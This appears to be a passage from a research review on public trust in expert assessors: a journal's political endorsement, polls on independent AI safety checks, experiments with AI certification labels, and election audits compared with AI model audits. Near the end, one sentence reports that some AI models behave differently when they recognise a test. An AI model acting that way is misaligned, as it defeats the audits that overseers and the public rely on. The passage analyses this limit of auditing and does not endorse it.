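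*Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang told a random part of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and showed the rest a message about the journal's new visual design (*Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*). Among Trump supporters, being told about the endorsement lowered ratings of how well informed *Nature*'s advice was by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of its impartiality by 0.63, which are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' ratings rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

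Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, while the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37.1 percent of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not detectably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump. On this evidence, it substantially harmed the journal and brought no benefit, although the editors might reply that they endorsed Biden because they thought it right, whatever the effect on votes.

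Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"*, reran Zhang's analysis and tried alternative methods. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen. Because they used Zhang's own data, they could not show whether a new sample would react the same way.

A more recent null result also suggests that distrust does not always spread. Viskupič and Wiltse (2025), in *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*, surveyed registered voters in South Dakota in April 2024. Mentioning the COVID-19 vaccine in a message about flu shots did not significantly change people's willingness to get one, even among Republicans. But the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of about 40 percent in the odds of getting a flu shot, or a rise of about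 70 percent.

Experts can still speak about policy. Zhang cites earlier research in which scientists who advocated climate policies did not necessarily lose credibility. Credibility seems to suffer when they endorse a candidate, and it suffered most among people who had not expected *Nature* to do so. An AI testing body with a reputation for neutrality would therefore have the most to lose from an endorsement.

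### The limits of a single message

Survey experiments are good at showing the immediate effect of one message on people who have read it, but in ordinary life most people would not do so. Kerr and colleagues excluded participants who failed an attention check, whereas 59 percent of the people who saw Larsen's advertisement left before the tenth second. Timing also matters. *Assessing WHO's influence*, which tested endorsements in late 2020, cautions that they may have had more effect then than they would once vaccines had become familiar and politicised.

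An experiment also cannot reproduce an agency's years of conduct in a paragraph. Batteux's participants read about an imaginary official who made one announcement and one mistake. The CDC in 2026 has a history with its audience, and people who already think an agency is evasive might take a frank statement from it as a trick. Only studies that follow the same people for years could show whether candour builds the kind of trust Petersen hopes for, and even the Czech study lasted only nine months.

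The other large gap is that the experiments on candour don't include hostile messages. An agency discloses a weakness, and participants consider it without hearing a politician, rival company or television host use it against the agency. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment that did test an attack. Among its 316 participants, reading Trump's old anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines than reading his tweets about golf did, though the sample was small and unrepresentative.

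## Surveys of whom people trust to judge AI safety

Large majorities of Americans and Britons want somebody other than the developer to check powerful AI systems, but they agree much less on who should do it. The most popular choice in American polls is "independent experts", a term that does not yet refer to anyone in particular. The partisan gap in trust in the US government to regulate AI has already reversed, as the gap in trust in the CDC did in one series of polls. Americans are much less divided over AI scientists than over scientists in general.

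### Support for outside checks

Verasight, an American polling firm, surveyed 1,690 US adults between 18 and 29 June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 89 percent agreed that AI companies should have to let independent third parties review their most powerful models, including 91 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of Republicans. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. 81 percent thought the government should have the authority to block the release of a risky system, with almost no difference between the parties.

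Shares this high are easy to get when a question mentions no drawback, but support remained high when two other pollsters mentioned slower development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

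For most people, though, the burden of a delay in AI development falls on somebody else. Few rank AI among their main political concerns either. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 21 percent put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, while 61 percent chose inflation. The share choosing AI had tripled since December 2025, so politicians may soon have more reason to care about the issue.

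British support is about as high. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports that 88 percent of people in the UK thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of a product that risks serious harm. The sample is one of the better ones in this field, because the 3,513 adults who answered in late 2024 came from a probability panel, which recruits members at random instead of accepting volunteers (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that in the institute's next poll, of 1,928 adults in late 2025, 89 percent said independent regulation of AI was important and 82 percent supported mandatory safety testing. Parker works for the institute and was arguing for stricter laws, but Gallup found similar attitudes with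 a partner that has rather different priorities.

### Who should do the checking

Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release and let respondents choose more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72 percent, the government by 48 percent, and each company testing its own systems by 37 percent. When Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, only 48 percent included independent experts from outside government and the industry. Navigator's list was longer, which probably explains some of the difference. People may also be happy for experts to run tests without wanting them to make binding decisions.

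Support is lower when people can give only one answer. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, surveyed 1,000 adults online in August 2026. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 23 percent chose a federal agency similar to the FDA to monitor AI safety, more than chose any other option. Just Capital attributes this figure to daily AI users, but its other figures imply that it describes all the adults surveyed. The sample was not random, so small differences between the options mean little.

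*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research of 2,140 adults from a probability panel. Asked which political party would handle AI better, 39 percent said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. The parties don't assess AI systems themselves, but the head of any federal body that tests AI will normally owe the job to one of them.

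| Poll | Question | Answers allowed | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Several | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2024 (UK) | Who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely? | Several | Independent regulator 58%, developers 58% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom do you most trust to regulate AI? | Three | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none of these 17% |
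| Just Capital, August 2026 | Who should monitor AI safety? | One | FDA-like agency 23%, not sure 20%, industry coalition 18%, international board of industry experts 13% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to judge the safety of AI models? | One | US government 30%, Anthropic 14% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Which party do you trust to do a better job of handling AI? | One | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |

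The questions in the table are paraphrases. Verasight's respondents chose the government over one well-known developer by two to one, but 56 percent did not choose either over the other. The government's lead seems to come largely from distrust of the companies. Only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies proposed regulation out of a genuine wish to protect the public, and 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

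*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, reports on an October survey of 2,980 Americans. On the development of data centres, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59 percent did not trust the national government at all. Yet 76 percent of the same respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so many evidently want more regulation from a government they distrust.

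In Britain, 58 percent of people thought AI developers should be among those most responsible for safe use. This can be consistent with the figures above, because people can hold a company responsible without trusting it. Most would say that a car maker is responsible for its brakes, but few would accept its word that a recall was unnecessary. British people under 45 were more likely to choose the companies than a regulator, while those over 55 were more likely to choose the regulator.

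### What "none of the above" means

American adults most often chose "none of the above" when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports these results from a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, conducted through a nationally representative panel run by RAND, the research organisation where the three researchers work. Respondents strongly supported oversight, with 78 percent rating the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent giving it a 10.

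Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of having no opinion. Their statistical model gives this interpretation some support. The more people cared about American leadership in AI, the more likely they were to choose each of the other answers over "none of the above", even a foreign government or no oversight. Wanting America to lead is unlikely to make people trust a foreign government. More likely, people who care about the subject have opinions about it, and many of those who chose "none of the above" had not thought about it much.

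But people who chose "none of the above" when asked whom they trust may in fact trust none of the options. RAND's list had no "don't know" option, so the undecided and the distrustful had to give the same answer. The same model also suggests that people who chose "none of the above" cared about oversight. They rated the importance of monitoring higher than people who chose private firms did, and about as high as people who chose a public-private partnership. In other polls, 17 percent of Navigator's respondents trusted nobody on its list and 20 percent of Just Capital's were not sure, so RAND's "none of the above" group probably includes large numbers of both distrustful and undecided people.

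A bigger problem is that Sargent and colleagues asked about managing and operating AI, so the answers show whom people would put in charge of the technology, not whom they would trust to judge its safety. A passenger can trust the aviation regulator to inspect aircraft without wanting its officials to fly them. The researchers had a fair reason for asking this way, because they expected the public to find managing and operating AI easier to think about than the design of institutions.

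The distinction affects how much support an international assessor could expect. Among RAND's respondents who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues also conclude that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI. But when Navigator asked about regulation, only 21 percent included an international organisation among their three choices. Navigator gave a body run by the United Nations as an example, which may have put some people off.

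### How partisan trust in AI assessors is

The clearest partisan reversal is in confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70 percent in 2024, when Biden was president, to 61 percent in February 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 54 to 74 percent.

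Some of this change came quickly. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, a separate Pew survey found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (reported in The Next Web, 2026). By then the new administration had done little on AI beyond revoking Biden's executive order on AI safety on Trump's first day back in office. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

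The reversal is much smaller than the one in the Harvard polls on the CDC, but here too confidence in the government fell more among its opponents than it rose among its supporters. Most Republicans still doubt that a Republican administration can regulate AI effectively. The main problem for AI regulation is therefore low trust overall, and a moderate party division adds to it.

Pew's question does not show why people distrust the government on AI. A Democrat may think that the Trump administration would judge AI systems badly, or that it does not want to regulate them at all. In the University of Southern California poll, 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so much of the distrust is probably about its unwillingness to regulate. If so, a careful federal testing programme might regain some Democrats' trust, which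 would be harder if they rejected anything a Trump appointee signed.

Party matters much less to people's views on who should have the final say. When Verasight asked who should have final authority if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 percent chose the government and 15 percent chose the companies. Among Democrats, 53 percent chose the government, as did 52 percent of Republicans. Democrats gave this answer while Trump was president, which suggests that many of them accept the government's authority to decide without trusting its judgement. Fewer people might have chosen the government if the alternative had been a court or an independent commission.

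Americans rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than scientists in general, though they rate AI scientists' competence fairly well. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national probability samples of more than 1,500 Americans the same thirteen questions about different kinds of scientists, on a scale from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general, and 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values, compared with 3.19. They scored 3.65 for competence. Their lowest score, 2.33, was on the question about unintended consequences.

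Political divisions over AI scientists were small. Averaged over all thirteen questions, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology explained about 2 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists and 17 percent of the variation in views of scientists in general. The gap for AI scientists had narrowed from 0.48 a year earlier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) similarly found, in a web survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, that AI was not a polarised issue even though the parties differed in their trust in scientists.

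This gives an AI assessor staffed by scientists a low but fairly even starting point. If trust depends on shared values, as Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist argue, the low score for shared values is especially worrying. The small political gap may not last. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter says that AI has not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Both surveys also came before the government's public dispute with Anthropic in 2026. During the pandemic, one party quickly lost confidence in scientists.

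### Where governments are more trusted

Among people in 30 countries surveyed in 2025, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the survey of 23,216 adults, conducted in March and April by the polling company Ipsos. On average, 54 percent trusted their government, compared with 31 percent in the United States. Japan and Hungary were just above the United States, while Britain had 39 percent and Canada 40. Singapore was highest with 81 percent, followed by Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

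The American figure depends on the question. In Pew's global survey that spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Neither survey found majority trust in the country's own regulator. The high Asian figures could overstate trust, since people in countries with less political freedom may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. The figures also don't show that those governments are better at judging AI.

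A foreign or international assessor does not seem to be an easy substitute for a domestic one. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. The European Union leads partly because several of the countries are members and people tend to trust their own authorities most. Still, 43 percent of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI, almost exactly as many as trusted their own government. An American who distrusts the US government may therefore give some weight to a European finding, although Pew did not ask whom people would believe if the two disagreed.

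A country's general trust in government is a poor guide to how its people will see AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey that asked people whether they were confident of six good outcomes from governments' use of AI, such as fair treatment and protection of personal data. On average across OECD countries, 35 percent were confident of none. Individuals who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic, but high-trust countries were not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones. Norway, for example, has high trust but was among the more sceptical countries.

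These answers are about governments as users of AI, so they give little direct evidence of whether people trust governments to judge it. They suggest that a well-regarded government's reputation may not carry over to a new AI regulator. For each outcome, about a quarter of respondents had no firm view, either giving a neutral answer or saying they did not know.

### The appeal of unnamed experts

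Independent experts have an advantage over every other option in these polls because the term doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Someone asked about the government can picture a president they dislike, and someone asked about AI companies can picture a billionaire. When asked about "independent experts", a conservative can imagine an engineer who dislikes bureaucrats, while a liberal can imagine a professor who has never taken corporate money. Two people who give this same answer might well reject the expert the other has in mind.

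Research on scientists supports this suspicion. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reviews work showing that Americans generally think well of science but often cannot name a living scientist. People also had more confidence in the health agencies' career scientists, who are mostly anonymous, than in Anthony Fauci.

A small Verasight experiment shows that a name can affect support, although it concerned a policy and not an assessor. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random part of the sample that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. Republican support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. Only some of the Republicans saw each version, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect.

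A real assessor would also have funders, a director and a record of past decisions. It would need access to the models, which currently usually requires an agreement with the developer. METR's arrangements with Anthropic show how quickly such agreements raise questions about independence. If a government instead funded the work and compelled developers to give access, some people would see the assessor as part of the government. Many AI specialists have worked for the companies or hope to, so an assessor described in a questionnaire as "outside both government and the industry" would be hard to staff.

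The preference for independence is probably still genuine. It appears in both countries and both American parties, and it fits people's other complaints. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's second poll, 84 percent worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. The polls cannot show how much independence people would give up for greater expertise or firmer powers. Conjoint experiments, in which researchers vary a regulator's features at random, could estimate this.

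The best available guess at how people would respond to named AI experts comes from medicine. About the same share of people have confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics as in the unnamed AI testers Gallup asked about, but little more than half that share would side with the Academy against the CDC.

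## Experiments on audits of AI systems and elections

Most Americans want independent experts to check AI systems, but polls cannot show whether people would believe the experts' findings. Researchers can test this more directly with experiments in which they describe an AI system or an election, invent an audit of it, and vary who did the audit and what it found. People usually trust an AI system more when it has a certification label, even if no audit took place. The best evidence on how audits affect trust when the public is divided by party comes from American elections, where audits have raised confidence a little but left most of the gap between the parties in place.

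### Labels on imaginary systems

A certification label is a mark that an AI system receives for passing an audit, so that users can rely on the result without reading the audit. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), an early study of the idea, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 Swiss adults. Survey participants rated their trust in two AI systems from 0 to 100, read about a real Swiss label for digital services, and then rated the same systems again as if each had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for systems that make weighty decisions, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants, and from 67 to 73 for systems that do lower-stakes tasks, such as recommending music.

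By the usual conventions these effects are small to medium, and the design may have exaggerated them, because people who rate a system, read about a label and then rate the system again can guess what the researchers hope to see. Although 81 percent of participants preferred AI with a label, only 55 percent thought the label dealt with their concerns about AI, and some interviewees pointed out that it didn't show how often a system was right.

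In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) reduced the guessing problem by comparing people who saw a label with people who did not. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying to a company that used MyJob, an invented AI system, to screen applicants. On seven-point scales, those who saw a label rated MyJob's competence 0.95 points higher and their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher. In the second experiment, with 232 people, the gains were about twice as large. A label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised competence ratings by another 0.55 points.

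The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young, well-educated people living in Germany. The third experiment is a better guide, because its 846 participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Average ratings of competence were 4.27 without a label and 5.06 with one, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Average ratings of intention to use the system were 3.40 and 4.04, respectively, about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The label worked about as well for job applications as for music recommendations, whereas the Swiss participants had responded more when the stakes were high.

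The third experiment also measured how labelling one AI system affects ratings of an unlabelled competitor. Each participant rated two systems, and half of the participants saw a label on only one of them. They rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among participants who saw no labels, and were also less willing to use it. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but a developer without a label would lose trust even if its product had not changed.

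A labelling scheme should lower trust in an unlabelled system that failed an audit. But a small developer that cannot afford an audit, or is still waiting for one, would lose trust too. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing label does not show whether a system failed or its developer never applied. The loss may be smaller in ordinary life, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no label, and few companies would advertise that.

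### Trust without an audit

MyJob is fictional, so nobody had audited it. Participants still trusted it more after reading that a foundation's panel of experts had checked it against set criteria. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people would trust a careful auditor's label more than a careless auditor's. On the evidence so far, a label may raise trust even if the audit behind it is poor.

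The result for the seven principles adds to this worry, because listing them raised trust again without giving participants any further evidence that MyJob met them. A careless certifier could print the same list. Some of the Swiss interviewees feared that a label could encourage "blind trust", and Scharowski and colleagues cite the CE mark as a precedent. Manufacturers place this mark on products to declare that they meet European standards, but some products carry it without meeting them. A developer that chooses and pays its own certifier also has a reason to pick a lenient one, because it benefits mostly from the label and little from rigorous checks.

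*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems had no general effect on trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated financial advice, cites two other experiments in which labels had no effect and a third in which they helped only when the system did not already seem trustworthy enough.

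One plausible reason for the mixed results is the issuer. The foundation in de Almeida's third experiment was unnamed and had no track record or opponents, much like the "independent experts" in opinion polls. A real agency would have a reputation. If Wischnewski's finding holds for governments, a federal label would mostly reassure people who already trusted the federal government, and the party that distrusted it would hardly react. Bayes' theorem would predict this weak reaction among people who think the agency approves nearly everything. But Wischnewski and colleagues could not randomly assign people to trust an issuer, and people who trust institutions may be easier to reassure in general.

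The effect may also fade as labels multiply. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues describe consumers' growing scepticism towards web seals, the badges that websites display to show they have been certified. People who work with AI labels have the same concern. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central issuer so that companies could not each invent their own label. Others liked the idea of open criteria that anyone could check.

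### Who awards the certificate

When Scharowski and colleagues asked their Swiss participants who should award a label, 49 percent named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested this preference in Britain, which they chose because it had the lowest trust in government in Europe. Each of 404 adults rated one type of certifier for eight uses of AI, including policing, medical scans and insurance prices. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for a company's own declaration.

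Only the government's leads over the commercial auditor and the company were statistically significant. These leads came from health and public safety, where British people are used to government regulators. In finance and social benefits, the choice of certifier made no clear difference. Participants' politics did not significantly affect their approval, so a low-trust public may still prefer a government certifier. Americans in Gallup's poll preferred independent experts to the government, but Blösser and Weihrauch did not offer independent experts as an option.

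Surprisingly, Blösser and Weihrauch's participants approved of a company's own declaration as much as they approved of an outside auditor. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents rewarded firms for having audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The results may differ because the 2026 study was a conjoint experiment, in which an external audit could appear beside a self-audit, while Blösser and Weihrauch showed each participant only one certifier. In their pilot study, 302 people rated every type of certifier, and the differences between types were more pronounced.

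People seem to value independence when they can compare an independent assessment with one that is not, but otherwise they may not notice that it is missing. Labels on real products usually appear alone, so a company that awarded itself a badge might gain nearly as much trust as one that had paid for an outside audit, at least until a critic pointed out the difference.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

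People may care less about who runs an AI regulator than about what it is for. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

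People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals that put innovation first roughly 44 percent of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety held in all three areas, but the preference for government disappeared in the workplace, where companies already run most of the systems.

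| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
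| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The Chinese result on safety was in the same direction as the others but narrowly missed statistical significance. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries whose citizens did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that national competition explains this exception, and that Brazilians are more open to company control because their state is less well equipped to govern complex technology. Both explanations are reasonable, but seven countries are too few to test them.

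Left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences about how to regulate AI, and neither ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people wanted regulation at all. A comparison across seven countries could hide a political split within one of them, but Verasight's American polling also found Democrats and Republicans almost equally willing to give the government the final say. Preferences differed more by class. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety and more on government control than everyone else did. The people who design AI rules mostly belong to that group and may misjudge what the public wants from those rules.

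These results are encouraging for a country where trust is divided, because more people agree on the aim than on who should pursue it. But participants only chose "safety" over "innovation" in the abstract, which is easier than accepting a particular regulator's verdict that a particular model is safe. People who agree that safety comes first can still disagree about whether a given model is safe.

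### Confidence in the count

American elections are a harder test because the two parties distrust a specific verdict to very different degrees. After an election, officials check the count by comparing paper ballots, usually a sample, with the voting system's totals. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Post-election audits*, every state now does this in some form, whereas fewer than 25 states required it in 2008. Over a similar period, Americans' trust in elections fell, mainly among Republicans (Stewart 2022). More auditing did not prevent a large loss of trust, although trust might have fallen further without it.

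*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that tested which features of an audit matter. In one experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more, and a second also read that audits had not changed the outcome. The third and fourth groups read that an audit had found a difference of 0.02 percent and 1 percent, respectively, in one state's vote total, but that the outcome stood.

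Saying only that audits had taken place did not raise confidence. Adding either figure raised confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, but only by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not make people significantly more likely to think that the election was accurate and secure. Surprisingly, an audit with a reported error reassured people more than an audit without one. The specific figure may have made the audit more believable, as specific bad news made health authorities more believable in Petersen's vaccine experiment.

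Partisanship mattered far more than audits did. Among people who read nothing about audits, Democrats' confidence that the right candidate had won was about 0.45 higher than Republicans' on the same scale, more than seven times the effect of the most reassuring audit. Jaffe and colleagues rightly stress that Democrats and Republicans reacted to audits in much the same way, which means that audits did little to narrow the gap between them.

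In the conjoint part of the survey, participants compared two counties and chose the one whose results they trusted more. The audits varied in six ways:

| Feature | What participants saw | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the results | Posted publicly, given to the media, or not shared | Largest effect; public posting raised confidence most, and secrecy lowered it |
| Share of votes audited | 1%, 5% or 10% | Larger audits raised confidence |
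| Who did the audit | Local officials, state officials or an outside contractor | Contractors raised confidence overall but divided the parties |
| Error found | 0, 10 or 100 ballots | No consistent effect |
| Winner's party | Democrat or Republican | None overall, because the two parties' reactions cancelled out |
| Office | President or school board | None overall, with a very small party difference |

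How officials conducted an audit therefore mattered more than what they found. But the largest error in the comparison was 100 ballots. The researchers chose that limit because real audits rarely find more, and they restrict their conclusion to audits that do not uncover exceptionally large errors. In the published version, *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe and colleagues conclude that audits increase voter trust. In the earlier draft, they called the effect of confirming a result "very weak", a description that fits the numbers better.

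The parties disagreed most clearly over who should audit. Republicans and independents strongly preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to events in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 election result. They surveyed people only once, after both reviews, so they cannot show that opinions changed. But the explanation fits their finding that opinions on audits in general did not divide by party. Most Democrats but only 13 percent of Republicans thought that fewer than 1 percent of ballots are miscounted, yet similar shares of both parties agreed that audits are good at detecting errors.

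The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a survey of more than 6,000 Americans in the days before the 2024 election. Seeing a visual summary of a real audit raised participants' confidence in the jurisdiction that had conducted it, but they saw no opposing arguments.

Confidence in an audit may also depend on who else endorses it. In a conjoint experiment in *When do voters see fraud?*, participants thought a vote count was more reliable if a party's agent, an election official or a non-partisan observer had co-signed it. This held regardless of participants' party or their trust in electoral institutions, which makes co-signing one of the few methods shown to work on people with low trust.

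### Georgia and Arizona

In Georgia, a full hand count overseen by an official from the losing party evidently did not settle the dispute over the 2020 presidential election. Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, was in charge of the recount of roughly five million ballots, which confirmed that Joe Biden had won. Donald Trump later telephoned Raffensperger and asked him to "find" 11,700 votes. In March 2021, Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, signed a law tightening voting rules and spoke of a "crisis of confidence in the ballot box", according to MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Voter confidence*.

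In 2021, Arizona's Republican-controlled legislature hired Cyber Ninjas, a cybersecurity company, to review the ballots from Maricopa County, the largest in the state. Democrats attacked the review as partisan from the beginning, but the company's hand count showed that Biden had won the county. In theory this should have been very persuasive, because people who doubted Biden's win had chosen the auditor.

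Audits of the 2020 election seem to have persuaded few of the people who doubted the result. In November 2021, about two months after the Arizona review ended, the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 Election Integrity Survey* (2021) found that Republicans and Trump voters still distrusted the result, even though states had done more audits than ever before. After Trump had returned to office, Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) brought the scattered audits together in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*.

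The evidence had some effect over time. According to MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Voter trust* (2023), the share of Republicans who said they had solid evidence that Biden was not the legitimate winner fell from 54 to 33 percent, while the share who said they had only a suspicion doubled from 15 to 30 percent. The total share of doubters fell from 69 to 63 percent, so many people evidently became less sure of their reasons but kept their conclusion. The evidence also included dozens of failed lawsuits, so how much the audits contributed to this modest change is unknown.

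Politicians, meanwhile, can lower confidence in elections. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reports an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections in which reading such claims lowered confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* found that confidence shifted after Trump won in 2024, and suggests that this was partly because officials backed away from claims of fraud. A simpler explanation is that supporters of the winner usually trust an election more than supporters of the loser. Either explanation could account for the shift without any improvement in auditing.

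Voters may have liked the idea of the Arizona review more than the review itself. Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* announced that voters favoured "Arizona-style" audits, based on a poll in which 56 percent wanted every state to make ballots available for bipartisan review after an election. But the Arizona review was the work of one party, so the poll is better evidence of support for bipartisan reviews than for Arizona's. The poll's sponsor, the news site The National Pulse, had taken Trump's side.

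Experts also criticise these audits. The statistician Philip Stark, who helped develop the most rigorous methods of election auditing, argues that Georgia made errors in 2020 that no later count could repair. Stark (2024) calls recounts and audits under such conditions "security theater". Opponents of Trump made similar criticisms after the 2024 election. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, concluded that most swing states had not provided strong, independent evidence that their computerised results were correct. Wisconsin audited far more ballots than any other state but published its findings months after certifying the result, without details of the counts. Jaffe's evidence suggests that officials there focused on the size of the audit and neglected the feature that would have increased confidence most.

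### Counting ballots and judging models

An election audit has a right answer that can be found by counting. Republicans and Democrats who honestly count the same paper ballots will reach nearly the same total, which is how a company hired by one side came to confirm the other side's victory. Two honest assessors of an AI model can choose different tests, set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about whether its risk is "low". Election audits closed little of the party gap even though their results could be checked by counting, so AI audits would probably close even less of it once a dispute over AI became as partisan.

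The statistics of election audits do not apply to AI systems either. In a risk-limiting audit, the type that Stark helped develop, officials set in advance the largest chance they will accept of missing a wrong outcome. If that limit is 10 percent and the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 90 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. Officials can calculate this because they can draw a random sample from a fixed set of ballots. Nobody can list all the situations an AI model will meet, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas inspecting a ballot does not change it.

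Voters' tolerance of small errors is another finding that AI companies should be cautious about applying to their own systems. Anyone can see that a difference of 10 votes is harmless if the winner led by 1,000. AI has no such margin, so readers cannot judge for themselves whether a reported failure is too small to matter. Companies should still publish failures, and doing so may earn some trust.

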